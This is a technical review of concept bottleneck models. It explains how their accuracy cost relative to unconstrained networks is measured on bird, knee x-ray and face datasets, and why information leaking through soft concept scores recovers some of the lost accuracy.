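# The accuracy cost of concept bottleneck models compared with unconstrained neural networks

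## What a concept bottleneck model is and how its accuracy cost is measured

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two stages. It first scores a list of human-named concepts, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those scores alone. An ordinary network computes its answer from the input through layers of unnamed numbers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and standard form. Researchers had built similar attribute-based classifiers for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks later overtook them in accuracy.

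A person can inspect the concept scores behind a CBM's prediction and correct any that are wrong. But the list of concepts may leave out something an ordinary network would have used, which would make the CBM less accurate. To measure this loss, researchers test the CBM against a comparable network that lacks the constraint, so they have to decide what counts as comparable. Most of the evidence concerns images. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs and found that over 80% dealt exclusively with images.

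### From photograph to species

The bird model that Koh and colleagues built takes in a photograph, of a crow for example, as a grid of 299 by 299 colour pixels. An Inception-v3 network, which has already learned general visual features from the large ImageNet photo collection, turns the pixels into features. A further layer turns the features into 112 numbers, one for each bird attribute on a fixed list, such as black wing or medium size. Each number is a logit, an unbounded score that the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts into a probability. A logit of 2 for "black wing" means a probability of about 0.88.

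A single linear layer then predicts the species from the concept scores. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The species with the highest total is the prediction. The layer has 22,400 weights, 112 for each species, so anyone who wants to know why the model predicted "crow" rather than "raven" can compare the weights for those two species. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair as an example. If a black bird with a black beak is changed from medium to large and everything else stays the same, the prediction may switch from crow to raven.

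The input is x, the vector of k true concept values is c, and the true label is y. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the label head f maps those to a label. The full prediction is f(g(x)), which depends on x only through ĉ. Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) matches y, and concept accuracy is how often g(x) matches c. The design assumes that the input gives no further information about the label once the concepts are known, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. A concept set is incomplete if this assumption fails.

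To convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues only resized one layer to k units, one per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

### Training, and what the scores look like

Training requires examples labelled with concepts as well as the final label. Let L_Y be the task loss, which grows as the predicted label gets further from the true one, and let L_j be the equivalent loss for concept j. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures, each of which minimises its own loss summed over the training examples.

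- **Independent training** fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor minimises Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j), and the label head minimises L_Y(f(c), y), with the annotated concepts as its input. At test time the head receives g's predictions instead, mistakes included, although it learned only from true values.
- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to g's outputs by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The head can therefore adjust to the errors g tends to make.
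- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j). The task loss now reaches g as well, and can shift the concept scores in whatever direction helps the label.

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training; as it shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues searched over λ and kept the model with the highest task accuracy among those whose concept accuracy stayed high on validation data. This gave λ = 1 for knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. The concept term for birds sums over 112 attributes, so even at λ = 0.01 it contributes about 1.1 times the average loss per attribute. The accuracy gap of a joint model thus depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ, and is hard to interpret without the model's concept accuracy.

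Concept scores can be hard or soft. A hard score is 0 or 1, which the model gets by thresholding the concept's probability at 0.5. A soft score is the probability itself, or the logit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the two versions Boolean and fuzzy CBMs. If two birds' wings score 0.55 and 0.99 for blackness, the head receives a 1 for both in a hard model, but different values in a soft one. Koh and colleagues fed logits to the head in their sequential and joint bird models.

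Some later designs give each concept a vector of m numbers rather than one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses one notation for both cases. The function g returns k vectors of length m, and a scoring function s turns each vector into a probability that the user can inspect. In the simplest CBM, m = 1 and s returns its input unchanged. With longer vectors, the user inspects the probabilities while the head receives the vectors, and the two may contain different information.

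### Interventions

Suppose the concept predictor gave the crow a high score for "large" and the model predicted "raven". A birder who can see that the bird is medium-sized can replace the size scores with the true values, and the head then recomputes the species without retraining. This correction, called an intervention, changes the model's concept scores rather than the bird itself, and it can help even if the concept does not cause the label.

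In experiments, the corrections usually come from the annotation file instead of a birder. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced ĉ_j with c_j, correcting the concepts in a fixed order chosen on validation data. On birds, their sequential and joint heads took logits as input, so they set each corrected logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and the 95th if it was present, rather than to 0 or 1. They also corrected related attributes together, since someone who can name a wing's colour can fill in every wing-colour attribute. If the photograph did not show an attribute, they set its corrected value to 0.

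### What the baseline has to share

The accuracy gap is the baseline's task accuracy minus the concept model's, in percentage points. A negative gap means the concept model did better. For the gap to reflect only the concept layer, the two networks need the same backbone (the large network that extracts features), the same pretraining and training images, and similar tuning effort.

These conditions affect the measured accuracy gap. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), one CBM trained on the bird data for 100 passes had a species accuracy of 0.683 with a ResNet-18 backbone and 0.708 with Inception. This 2.5-point difference comes from the backbone, but a comparison between a ResNet-18 concept model and an Inception baseline would count it as accuracy lost to the bottleneck.

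Tuning is harder to equalise. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues searched learning rates, schedules and regularisation strengths separately for each model. Espinosa Zarlenga reused settings from earlier work to save computation. Using the same settings across models is defensible, but they may suit one architecture better than another, so it seems unwise to read much into a resulting gap of a point or so.

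The baseline and the CBM can also differ in size. The standard model of Koh and colleagues keeps the k-unit layer and drops only the concept loss. They also trained a variant without that layer, in case its narrowness reduced accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead matched the layer size of their "no concepts" network to that of their embedding model. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per concept, this baseline has 1,792 units in front of the label head, while a CBM with one score per concept has 112. The accuracy gap between this baseline and the plain CBM therefore reflects both tying the units to named concepts and having fewer units.

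An "unconstrained" baseline can mean several things. It is usually a fine-tuned network, which starts from pretrained weights and adjusts many or all of them to the task. Many recent CBMs instead freeze a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and train only the layers above it. The closest comparison for these models is a linear classifier on the same frozen features. If the concept layer and the label head are both linear, together they also form a linear classifier on those features, so the baseline can represent anything the CBM can, and the accuracy gap isolates the effect of the concept layer. The same CBM will usually look worse against a fine-tuned network, partly because its encoder is frozen.

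Another imbalance is that a CBM trained on the bird data receives 112 concept annotations with every photograph, while a standard network receives only the species. If the annotations help a network learn better features, the standard baseline understates how well an unconstrained network could do with the same data. Koh and colleagues therefore trained multitask networks, which predict the concepts as a side task from the same features they use to predict the label. The label prediction does not depend on the predicted concepts, so intervening on them does not change it.

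Some papers compare the concept model with a teacher, an existing opaque model whose outputs guide the concept model's training. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this method, called knowledge distillation, as a way to narrow the gap, and *AnyBottle* (2026) reports accuracy as a difference in points from a black-box teacher. This difference shows how much of the teacher's accuracy the concept model keeps, but it doesn't quite isolate the accuracy lost to the constraint, because the teacher's outputs give the concept model help that a network trained only on labels doesn't get.

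### Birds, knees and faces

Three datasets recur in this literature. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 59 per species. In the original release, each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes, supplied by a single crowdworker. These labels are instance-level, meaning they describe the individual bird in the photograph. Koh and colleagues judged them too noisy to use directly.

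Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked more than half the crows as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which left 112, in 28 groups such as wing colour and size. The resulting labels are class-level, meaning they are identical for every photograph of a species. If 60% of a species' photographs show a black male and the rest a brown female, the vote labels the brown birds black too. A bird with its wing hidden behind a branch is also labelled with its species' wing colour. Koh and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions but considered the approximation mostly true.

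The vote gives each species its own concept profile, so the 112 concepts determine the label completely. Researchers who want an incomplete set have to remove some concepts; Espinosa Zarlenga, for example, keeps 7 of the 28 groups at random, 22 concepts in all. The vote also affects concept accuracy. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model able to recognise the species by any means could look up its profile and score 100% on concepts without examining the bird's individual features.

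Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-ray observations from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of arthritis severity, which they reduced from five levels to four. The concepts are 10 clinical gradings of bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and hardening of the bone. They dropped another eight because at least 95% of the training x-rays showed no sign of them. The annotations are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. Radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, which makes the task unusually favourable to a concept model. Koh and colleagues treated the grade as a number from 0 to 3 and reported root mean square error, so a gap between models on OAI is in units of grade and does not convert into percentage points.

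*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020) gives its size as 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image with 40 yes-or-no attributes. CelebA has no natural label for a concept model to predict, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed one by reading the eight attributes closest to an even split as an eight-digit binary number, which yields 256 classes. They deliberately made the concept set incomplete by giving the model annotations for only six of the eight attributes, so knowing all six perfectly still leaves four possible classes. They used every twelfth image, about 16,900 in all, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

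### Legibility

Legibility is how well a person can explain a prediction using the named concepts the model displays. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two ways it can fail. The label head may use information that the displayed scores do not express. Or the head may use only the displayed scores, but a score called "curved beak" may respond to something a person would not recognise as a curved beak.

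Interpretability has no standard test. Knab and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition of it in the CBM literature and few studies with actual users. Espinosa Zarlenga lists the measurable proxies that researchers tend to use: task accuracy, concept accuracy, and whether the label improves as someone corrects more concepts. None of these is sufficient. A multitask network can have excellent task and concept accuracy even though its concept scores play no part in predicting the label. Interventions would expose this, since correcting a concept would not change the label. They are less helpful with a model that responds properly to corrections but also uses information that none of its displayed scores contains.

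## Why named concepts lose accuracy and how soft scores recover some of it

A CBM can be less accurate than an unconstrained network because its concepts leave out input information relevant to the label, its concept predictor gets some concepts wrong, or its label head is too simple to turn correct concepts into the correct label. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is lowering a model's accuracy. Soft concept scores make this hard to determine because they can carry information that the concepts themselves lack, and that information can compensate for all three problems.

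### Eight species and three concepts

In one example, an unconstrained network perfectly distinguishes eight equally common bird species from the pixels, while a CBM must classify them using three yes-or-no concepts. Three such concepts allow eight combinations, but these species use only six. Four species each have a unique combination, and the other four form two pairs that each share one. A label head that receives the true concept values can always identify the first four species but has to guess within each pair. Its accuracy is at most 4/8 + (4/8 × 1/2) = 75%, which is 25 points below the unconstrained network. When species are equally common, this ceiling is always the number of distinct combinations divided by the number of species, here 6/8.

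Information theory expresses the same loss in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely species. The mutual information I(Y;X) is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the input, and here it is all 3 bits. The concepts remove only 2.5. Half the time they settle the species, and half the time they leave a coin flip between twins, which is worth one bit. The missing half bit is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that the input adds for someone who already knows the true concepts. If the input determines the concepts, the parts add up exactly:

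I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

The last term is zero when the concept set is complete.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by training label heads on true concept values and removing some of the concepts. On CUB, accuracy fell from 100% with all 112 bird attributes to 83.6% with 22. By the counting rule above, 83.6% corresponds to about 167 distinct profiles among 200 species. On HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant, cutting 18 concepts to 10 reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 84.0%. The heads were small multi-layer networks working from true values, so the losses come almost entirely from missing information.

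### Errors in the predicted concepts

Now suppose the concept predictor gets each of the three concepts wrong 5% of the time, independently. All three are right for 0.95³ = 85.7% of birds. A fixed lookup table from combinations to species is then right about 0.857 × 0.75 = 64% of the time. (This counts a bird as an error if its predicted combination belongs to no species. Assigning the two spare combinations to a neighbouring species would add about a point.)

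A concept bottleneck model can predict the right label even when some of its concepts are wrong. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bird models on 45 of the CUB concepts and reached a concept accuracy of 94.8%. If the errors were independent, all 45 concepts would be right for only 9% of photographs, and a lookup table that needs every concept to be right would fail on the rest. Their hard models still classified the species correctly 46.5% or 56.1% of the time, depending on the label head. Species usually differ in several attributes, so a head that weighs many attributes together can tolerate a few wrong ones.

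Concept errors can still account for most of a model's error. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a label head on the true values of the ten knee x-ray concepts. The head's root mean square error was 0.16 of a grade when it received true values at test time and 0.44 when it received predicted ones. The head was the same, so the difference comes from the concept predictor.

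### A label head that is too simple

Suppose a bird belongs to species A if it has either a crest or a striped tail, and to species B if it has both or neither. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. A linear head computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and predicts species A if the total is positive. It therefore needs

- b ≤ 0, for a bird with neither feature;
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, for a bird with just one;
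- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, for a bird with both.

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear head classifies three of them correctly, for 75% accuracy. Here the concepts are complete and the head receives their true values, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from the head. Adding a hidden layer to the head would remove this loss, as would adding a third concept for "both present".

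A linear head fails on XOR because species A covers two opposite combinations. It can separate the classes if each has a single combination of its own. The head can then score each class by 2v·c − |v|², where v is that class's combination. This score is linear in c and is highest for the class whose combination is nearest to c. After the majority vote, each CUB species has a single combination of its own, which is why Parisini and colleagues found that a linear head could classify the species almost perfectly from the true concepts.

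Adding products of concepts to the labels of several synthetic datasets made the labels harder to predict with a linear head. Accuracy from true concepts fell from 100% to 80.7% on dSprites (simple flat shapes) and to 85.9% on 3dshapes (coloured solids in a room). The reported fall to 68.7% on a small tabular dataset is puzzling, because the printed label formula is equivalent to "concept 3 and at least one of the others", which a linear head can compute exactly by checking whether 2c₃ + c₁ + c₂ is at least 3.

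When concepts are predicted, accuracy also depends on the head. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's two hard CUB models used the same concept predictor, but one had a decision tree as its head and the other had an Entropy-Net, a neural network from which a person can extract logical rules. The choice of head accounts for the 9.6-point difference in their accuracy.

### Why soft scores escape the limit

The data processing inequality states that processing a piece of data cannot increase the information it holds about something else. If a model computes Z from X and then its prediction Ŷ from Z, then

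I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

When a head receives the true concepts, Z = C, so the head can extract at most I(Y;C) of information about Y. In the eight-species example, this limit is 2.5 bits, and accuracy cannot exceed 75% however large the head is.

The model computes a learned score from the image, not from the true concept, so the inequality limits I(Y;Ĉ) to at most I(Y;X), which is 3 bits, rather than to I(Y;C). The limit would be I(Y;C) if the score depended on the image only through the concept's true value, but ordinary CBM training does not ensure this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss rewards a score for containing information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the whole image and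 still satisfy the loss.

Suppose both species in a pair of twins have black wings, and the concept predictor gives 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the head can still separate the twins with a boundary at 0.94. If the second pair has a similar difference, accuracy rises from 75% to 100% for birds whose concepts the model predicts correctly. One extra unnamed bit that distinguished the twins in each pair would restore the same 25 points, and side-channel designs add such inputs openly. With soft scores, the extra information is in a number labelled "black wing", and a user who reads 0.97 has no reason to think 0.91 would have meant another species.

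Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a real pair of this kind, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. Their tree could not separate the two species using hard concepts, but it could by splitting the soft score for "solid breast pattern" at a probability of 0.70.

### Defining and measuring leakage

Leakage is information in a concept's score beyond what the concept's true value conveys, but researchers define and measure it in several ways. The broadest definition comes from Almudévar and colleagues, who say that the representation Z_j of concept j is free of leakage if

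I(Z_j;X|C_j) = 0.

In other words, someone who knows the concept's true value can learn nothing more about the image from the score. This covers every kind of extra information, including background details irrelevant to the label.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo count only extra information about the label, as do Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. Both define leakage as

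I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows all the true concepts. In the eight-species example it is half a bit once the soft scores separate both pairs of twins. It can never exceed I(Y;X|C), because the scores come from the input. Leakage in this sense can therefore replace information missing from the concepts, but no more than that.

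Parisini and colleagues instead compare each learned score with its own true concept, and separate leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y)),

which is positive if the score is more informative about the label than the true concept is. Their interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

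ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))),

which is positive if two scores are more closely related than the two concepts are. Averaging over concepts or pairs gives one number of each kind for a model.

The choice of definition matters in the XOR example. Suppose a model with a linear head outputs these scores for crest and striped tail:

| True concepts | Scores | Sum of scores | Species |
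|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| crest only | 1, 0.4 | 1.4 | A |
| striped tail only | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 | A |
| both | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | B |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a linear head that predicts species A when the sum exceeds 1.3 is always right. This works despite the limits of a linear head because each score also depends on the other concept. I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero because the true concepts already determine the label. But CTL is 1 for both concepts, the highest possible value, because each true concept alone is useless for predicting the species while each score alone identifies it. ICL is also 1. The joint measure can therefore be zero even when a person would badly misread the scores.

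These quantities are hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses on test data. They checked it on synthetic data, where they controlled how many input features fed into the concepts and how many fed only into the leakage. As they moved features from leakage to concepts, the estimate fell in nearly every setting. Gradient-boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, so small values probably deserve little weight. The validation was almost entirely synthetic, with only a preliminary test on jointly trained soft CBMs.

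### The experiments that exposed it

Margeloiu and colleagues gave each knee model one of the ten concepts and compared it with a head that received that concept's true value. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the heads. A model that used only its concept should have done about as well as the head, which suggests that the joint models also used other information. The tenth concept's true value was among the least useful, with an error of 0.80, yet the joint model built on it had the lowest error of the ten, 0.44. A joint model with all ten concepts did only slightly better, at 0.42.

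Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training and judged their sequential models to be about as good as the true concept. But the sequential models had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, which suggests that they had some leakage too.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage under sequential training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data. Both concepts were therefore false for every remaining image, so a label head using their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the concept predictor without any parity labels and froze it. A label head trained on its probabilities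 reached 69% accuracy.

A network's confidence that a digit is not a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary it has learned for 4s, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and this direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. The concept predictor was not trained to encode parity, but its scores preserved some information about how the images varied, and the label head used that information to predict parity.

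*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) tests this on Blobs, a dataset of four clusters of points on a plane. The two lower clusters, at heights −2 and −1, lack the concept, and the two upper clusters, at 1 and 2, have it. The clusters at −2 and 1 belong to one class and those at −1 and 2 to the other, so knowing the concept does not help to predict the class. But a concept predictor that computes σ(height) gives the four cluster centres scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which are enough to tell the classes apart. In the experiment, task accuracy was 0.495 with hard scores and 0.856 with soft scores. In a second dataset, where the concept was false for every point, the accuracies were 0.474 and 0.981. The label head classified each point by its three nearest neighbours in the space of concept scores, so the result does not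 depend on successfully training a second network.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how far joint training can compensate for a missing concept. They drew three independent numbers and labelled an example positive if at least two were above zero. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but they gave the model only two. When these two signs agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, the third sign does, so the best possible accuracy from the two true signs is 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues mistakenly give this maximum as about 83%, although the network they trained on the true signs did reach 75%. That network's AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.875. The joint CBM with the same two concepts had an AUC of 0.999 and an accuracy above 90%. Each of its two concept scores also predicted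 the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where a score without leakage would give 0.5.

Two repairs failed in their tests. They first added a third unit with no assigned concept, hoping it would encode the missing sign, but it did so inconsistently between runs. They also tried concept whitening, which forces the units to be uncorrelated, but enough dependence remained that any of three digit concepts could still be predicted from any unit.

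The amount of leakage can also depend on a design choice as minor as whether the concept scores pass through a sigmoid. On a synthetic task with two input features, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a label head on true concepts and got 74.5% accuracy. A sequential CBM whose concept predictor was only 87.0% accurate reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network without concepts. When they passed the concept scores through a sigmoid, the CBM's accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and data were the same, so the 6.4-point drop reflects only the form of the scores.

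### Whether hard scores can leak

Thresholding the scores would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, and Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree. They split the MNIST image space with random planes, used the side of each plane an image fell on as a meaningless concept, and predicted parity from those concepts. With one random concept, accuracy was 55.8% using hard values and 59.2% using soft values. With 100, it was 78.3% and 92.4%, while a network using the pixels directly reached 99%. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call leakage through hard values "hard leakage" in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*.

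Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "leakage" means. Knowing which side of a random plane an image falls on gives information about parity, because odd and even digits lie in different parts of the image space. That information is part of I(Y;C), and no formula that compares scores with true concept values would count it as leakage. The experiment does show that a hard CBM's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

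Hard scores can also leak in the formal sense if their errors follow a pattern. In the eight-species example, suppose the model always gets one concept wrong for one twin, which moves that twin to one of the two unused combinations. A head trained on predicted concepts can learn that this combination means that twin. Task accuracy then rises from 75% to 87.5%, although concept accuracy drops to 95.8%. Parisini and colleagues avoid this by defining a hard model as one whose head was trained on true concept values, which don't contain the error pattern.

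### What removing leakage costs

The most direct evidence comes from Ragkousis and Parbhoo, who trained hard and soft models on the same three datasets, all with incomplete concepts. Morpho-MNIST describes handwritten digits by thickness, slant and other measurements, each sorted into three bins. The CUB models had 45 concepts. The third dataset, MIMIC, contains hospital records instead of images. Its task is to predict whether an intensive-care patient will survive, and its 18 concepts come from six organ-failure scores. The table gives task accuracy in per cent for models with the Entropy-Net head. Joint training used λ = 0.1.

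| Dataset | Hard | Soft, sequential | Soft, joint | Unconstrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST | 46.3 | 52.3 | 98.2 | 99.99 |
| CUB, 45 concepts | 56.1 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| MIMIC | 82.7 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 92.7 |

Replacing hard scores with jointly trained soft ones closes nearly all of the accuracy gap on Morpho-MNIST and more than half of it on CUB (from 28.3 points to 12.1). On MIMIC, it closes only about one point of a ten-point gap. Soft scores may therefore recover little of the lost accuracy, even when they are trained jointly and the concepts are incomplete.

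Concept accuracy shows little of this. On CUB, it was 94.8% for the hard model and 94.2% for the joint model, a difference of only 0.6 points, while their task accuracy differed by 16 points. On Morpho-MNIST, raising λ to 1 brought concept accuracy back to within about two points of the hard model's, but task accuracy was still 95.0%. Task accuracy fell to 56.1% only at λ = 100.

These comparisons probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by removing leakage alone, because a soft score also carries information about uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists entirely of points whose concept is ambiguous, so an uncertain concept score is good evidence for that class. Hard scores gave an accuracy of 0.519 and soft scores 0.997. They then ran the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, thresholded each output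 and averaged the results. This method, a form of Monte Carlo dropout, measures the network's uncertainty without passing on the raw score. Its accuracy reached 0.952 on the ambiguous dataset but stayed at 0.497 on Blobs, where only leakage could have improved it. On the parity task with no 4s or 5s to recognise, or its near equivalent, it gave 0.502, against 0.673 for ordinary soft scores. At least on toy data, then, a model can keep the benefit of uncertainty without the other information in soft scores. The formula I(Y;Ĉ|C) counts both as leakage.

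Ragkousis and Parbhoo also tried removing leakage from only part of the model. They fitted a decision tree to hard concepts and allowed soft scores only at the ends of branches where the hard concepts could no longer separate the classes. This tree reached 47.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 46.5% for the fully hard tree and 55.6% for a tree that could use soft scores throughout. This design also let them measure leakage in each branch. On one branch of a smaller Morpho-MNIST model, a soft score for "large length" added 0.230 bits of information about the label and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. With scores from a jointly trained model, the same branch gained 0.968 bits and reached 80.7%.

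Parisini and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the concept loss, across five datasets. Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero in soft models, and it stayed higher when the head received logits instead of probabilities. At very high λ, models sometimes failed to learn the task, and leakage could rise again. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and making the task too complex for a linear head increased it in 7 of 9. When concepts were missing, soft models trained with low λ were about as accurate on the task as models with the complete set, but they lost accuracy when λ was high. One would expect this if leakage had been supplying the missing information.

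Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on 3dshapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both scored 100% on the task and on the concepts. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model's accuracy did not change, while the second's fell to 67 points below that of a head trained on true concepts. The second model's head relied on details of the scores that the true values lack. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but imprecise warning sign.

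Some methods remove leakage through training instead of thresholding. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each concept's representation towards a fixed target, +3 if a binary concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and random noise that makes small deviations hard to use. If the penalty works fully, the score depends on the image only through the true concept. The data processing inequality then applies with C in place of X, and the eight-species model returns to 75% accuracy. Any method that eliminates leakage about the task therefore loses at least the accuracy that the missing concepts would have provided, unless someone adds concepts or another openly declared input.

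### When concept supervision helps

So far we have assumed that a network has enough data to learn whatever its inputs allow. With few examples, an unconstrained network may be much less accurate than it could become with more data, and a CBM can then be more accurate. In the eight-species example, the CBM with 5% concept errors scores 64%, and an unconstrained network trained on a handful of photographs per species might score lower. As the training set grows, the CBM's concept errors shrink and its accuracy approaches 75%, while the unconstrained network continues towards 100%. Koh and colleagues tested this kind of data efficiency on knee x-rays.

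Concepts can be quicker to learn partly because many classes share them. Each CUB attribute applies to at least 10 species, so it has at least about 590 positive examples, ten or more times as many as a single species. A network that learns "black wing" from many black-winged species can reuse it for a species it has rarely seen. The head then only has to learn how a limited number of attributes combine.

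How much the annotations add also depends on whether they describe classes or individual images. Class-level labels on CUB amount to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes. The network can learn from this table which species resemble each other and in what respect, but annotating another photograph then adds nothing beyond the species name. With instance-level labels, like those on the knee x-rays, every annotated image adds new information, so the benefit should be larger if the annotations are accurate.

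When a CBM beats a standard network on scarce data, the advantage may come from the concept annotations rather than the bottleneck. A multitask network trained on the same annotations could gain the same early advantage. It could also keep improving after the CBM has stopped, because it is not limited to the information the concepts carry about the label, I(Y;C).

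## Measured gaps when people supply the concept labels

The 2020 results from Koh and colleagues are a good place to start because the team trained its three CBMs alongside several unconstrained networks, including a multitask network that learned from the same concept annotations.

### Birds and knees in 2020

The table gives errors on test data, plus or minus two standard deviations across random seeds. Knee errors are root mean square errors, measured in grades. Bird errors are the percentage of photographs assigned to the wrong species, and the last two columns give the resulting accuracy gaps in percentage points.

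| Model | Knee error (OAI) | Bird error, % (CUB) | Bird gap from standard | Bird gap from multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Standard network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 | – | 1.3 |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3 ± 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
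| Multitask network | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 | −1.3 | – |

On birds, all three CBMs are less accurate than the standard network by more than the variation between seeds would explain. The loss came from training the units in the concept layer to predict named attributes. The layer's width does not seem to have reduced accuracy, since the standard network did about as well with a 112-unit layer as without one.

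More accurate concept predictions can explain little of the joint model's 4.4-point advantage over the sequential model, because the joint model got 3.1% of attributes wrong and the sequential model 3.4%, or about 3.5 and 3.8 attributes per photograph. Leakage is a more likely explanation, because joint training lets the task loss adjust the concept scores. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose label head received probabilities instead of logits. Its species error was 22.4%, so it lost more than half of the advantage. They suspected that the sigmoid, which converts logits to probabilities, makes the network harder to train. The sigmoid may also have removed extra information from the scores, as it seems to have done in the synthetic experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues.

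On the knee-grading task, the joint and sequential CBMs had an error 0.023 of a grade lower than the standard network's. The multitask network's error was 0.007 higher than theirs, a difference within the variation between seeds. About 70% of the improvement therefore seems to come from the concept annotations, which a network can use without a bottleneck.

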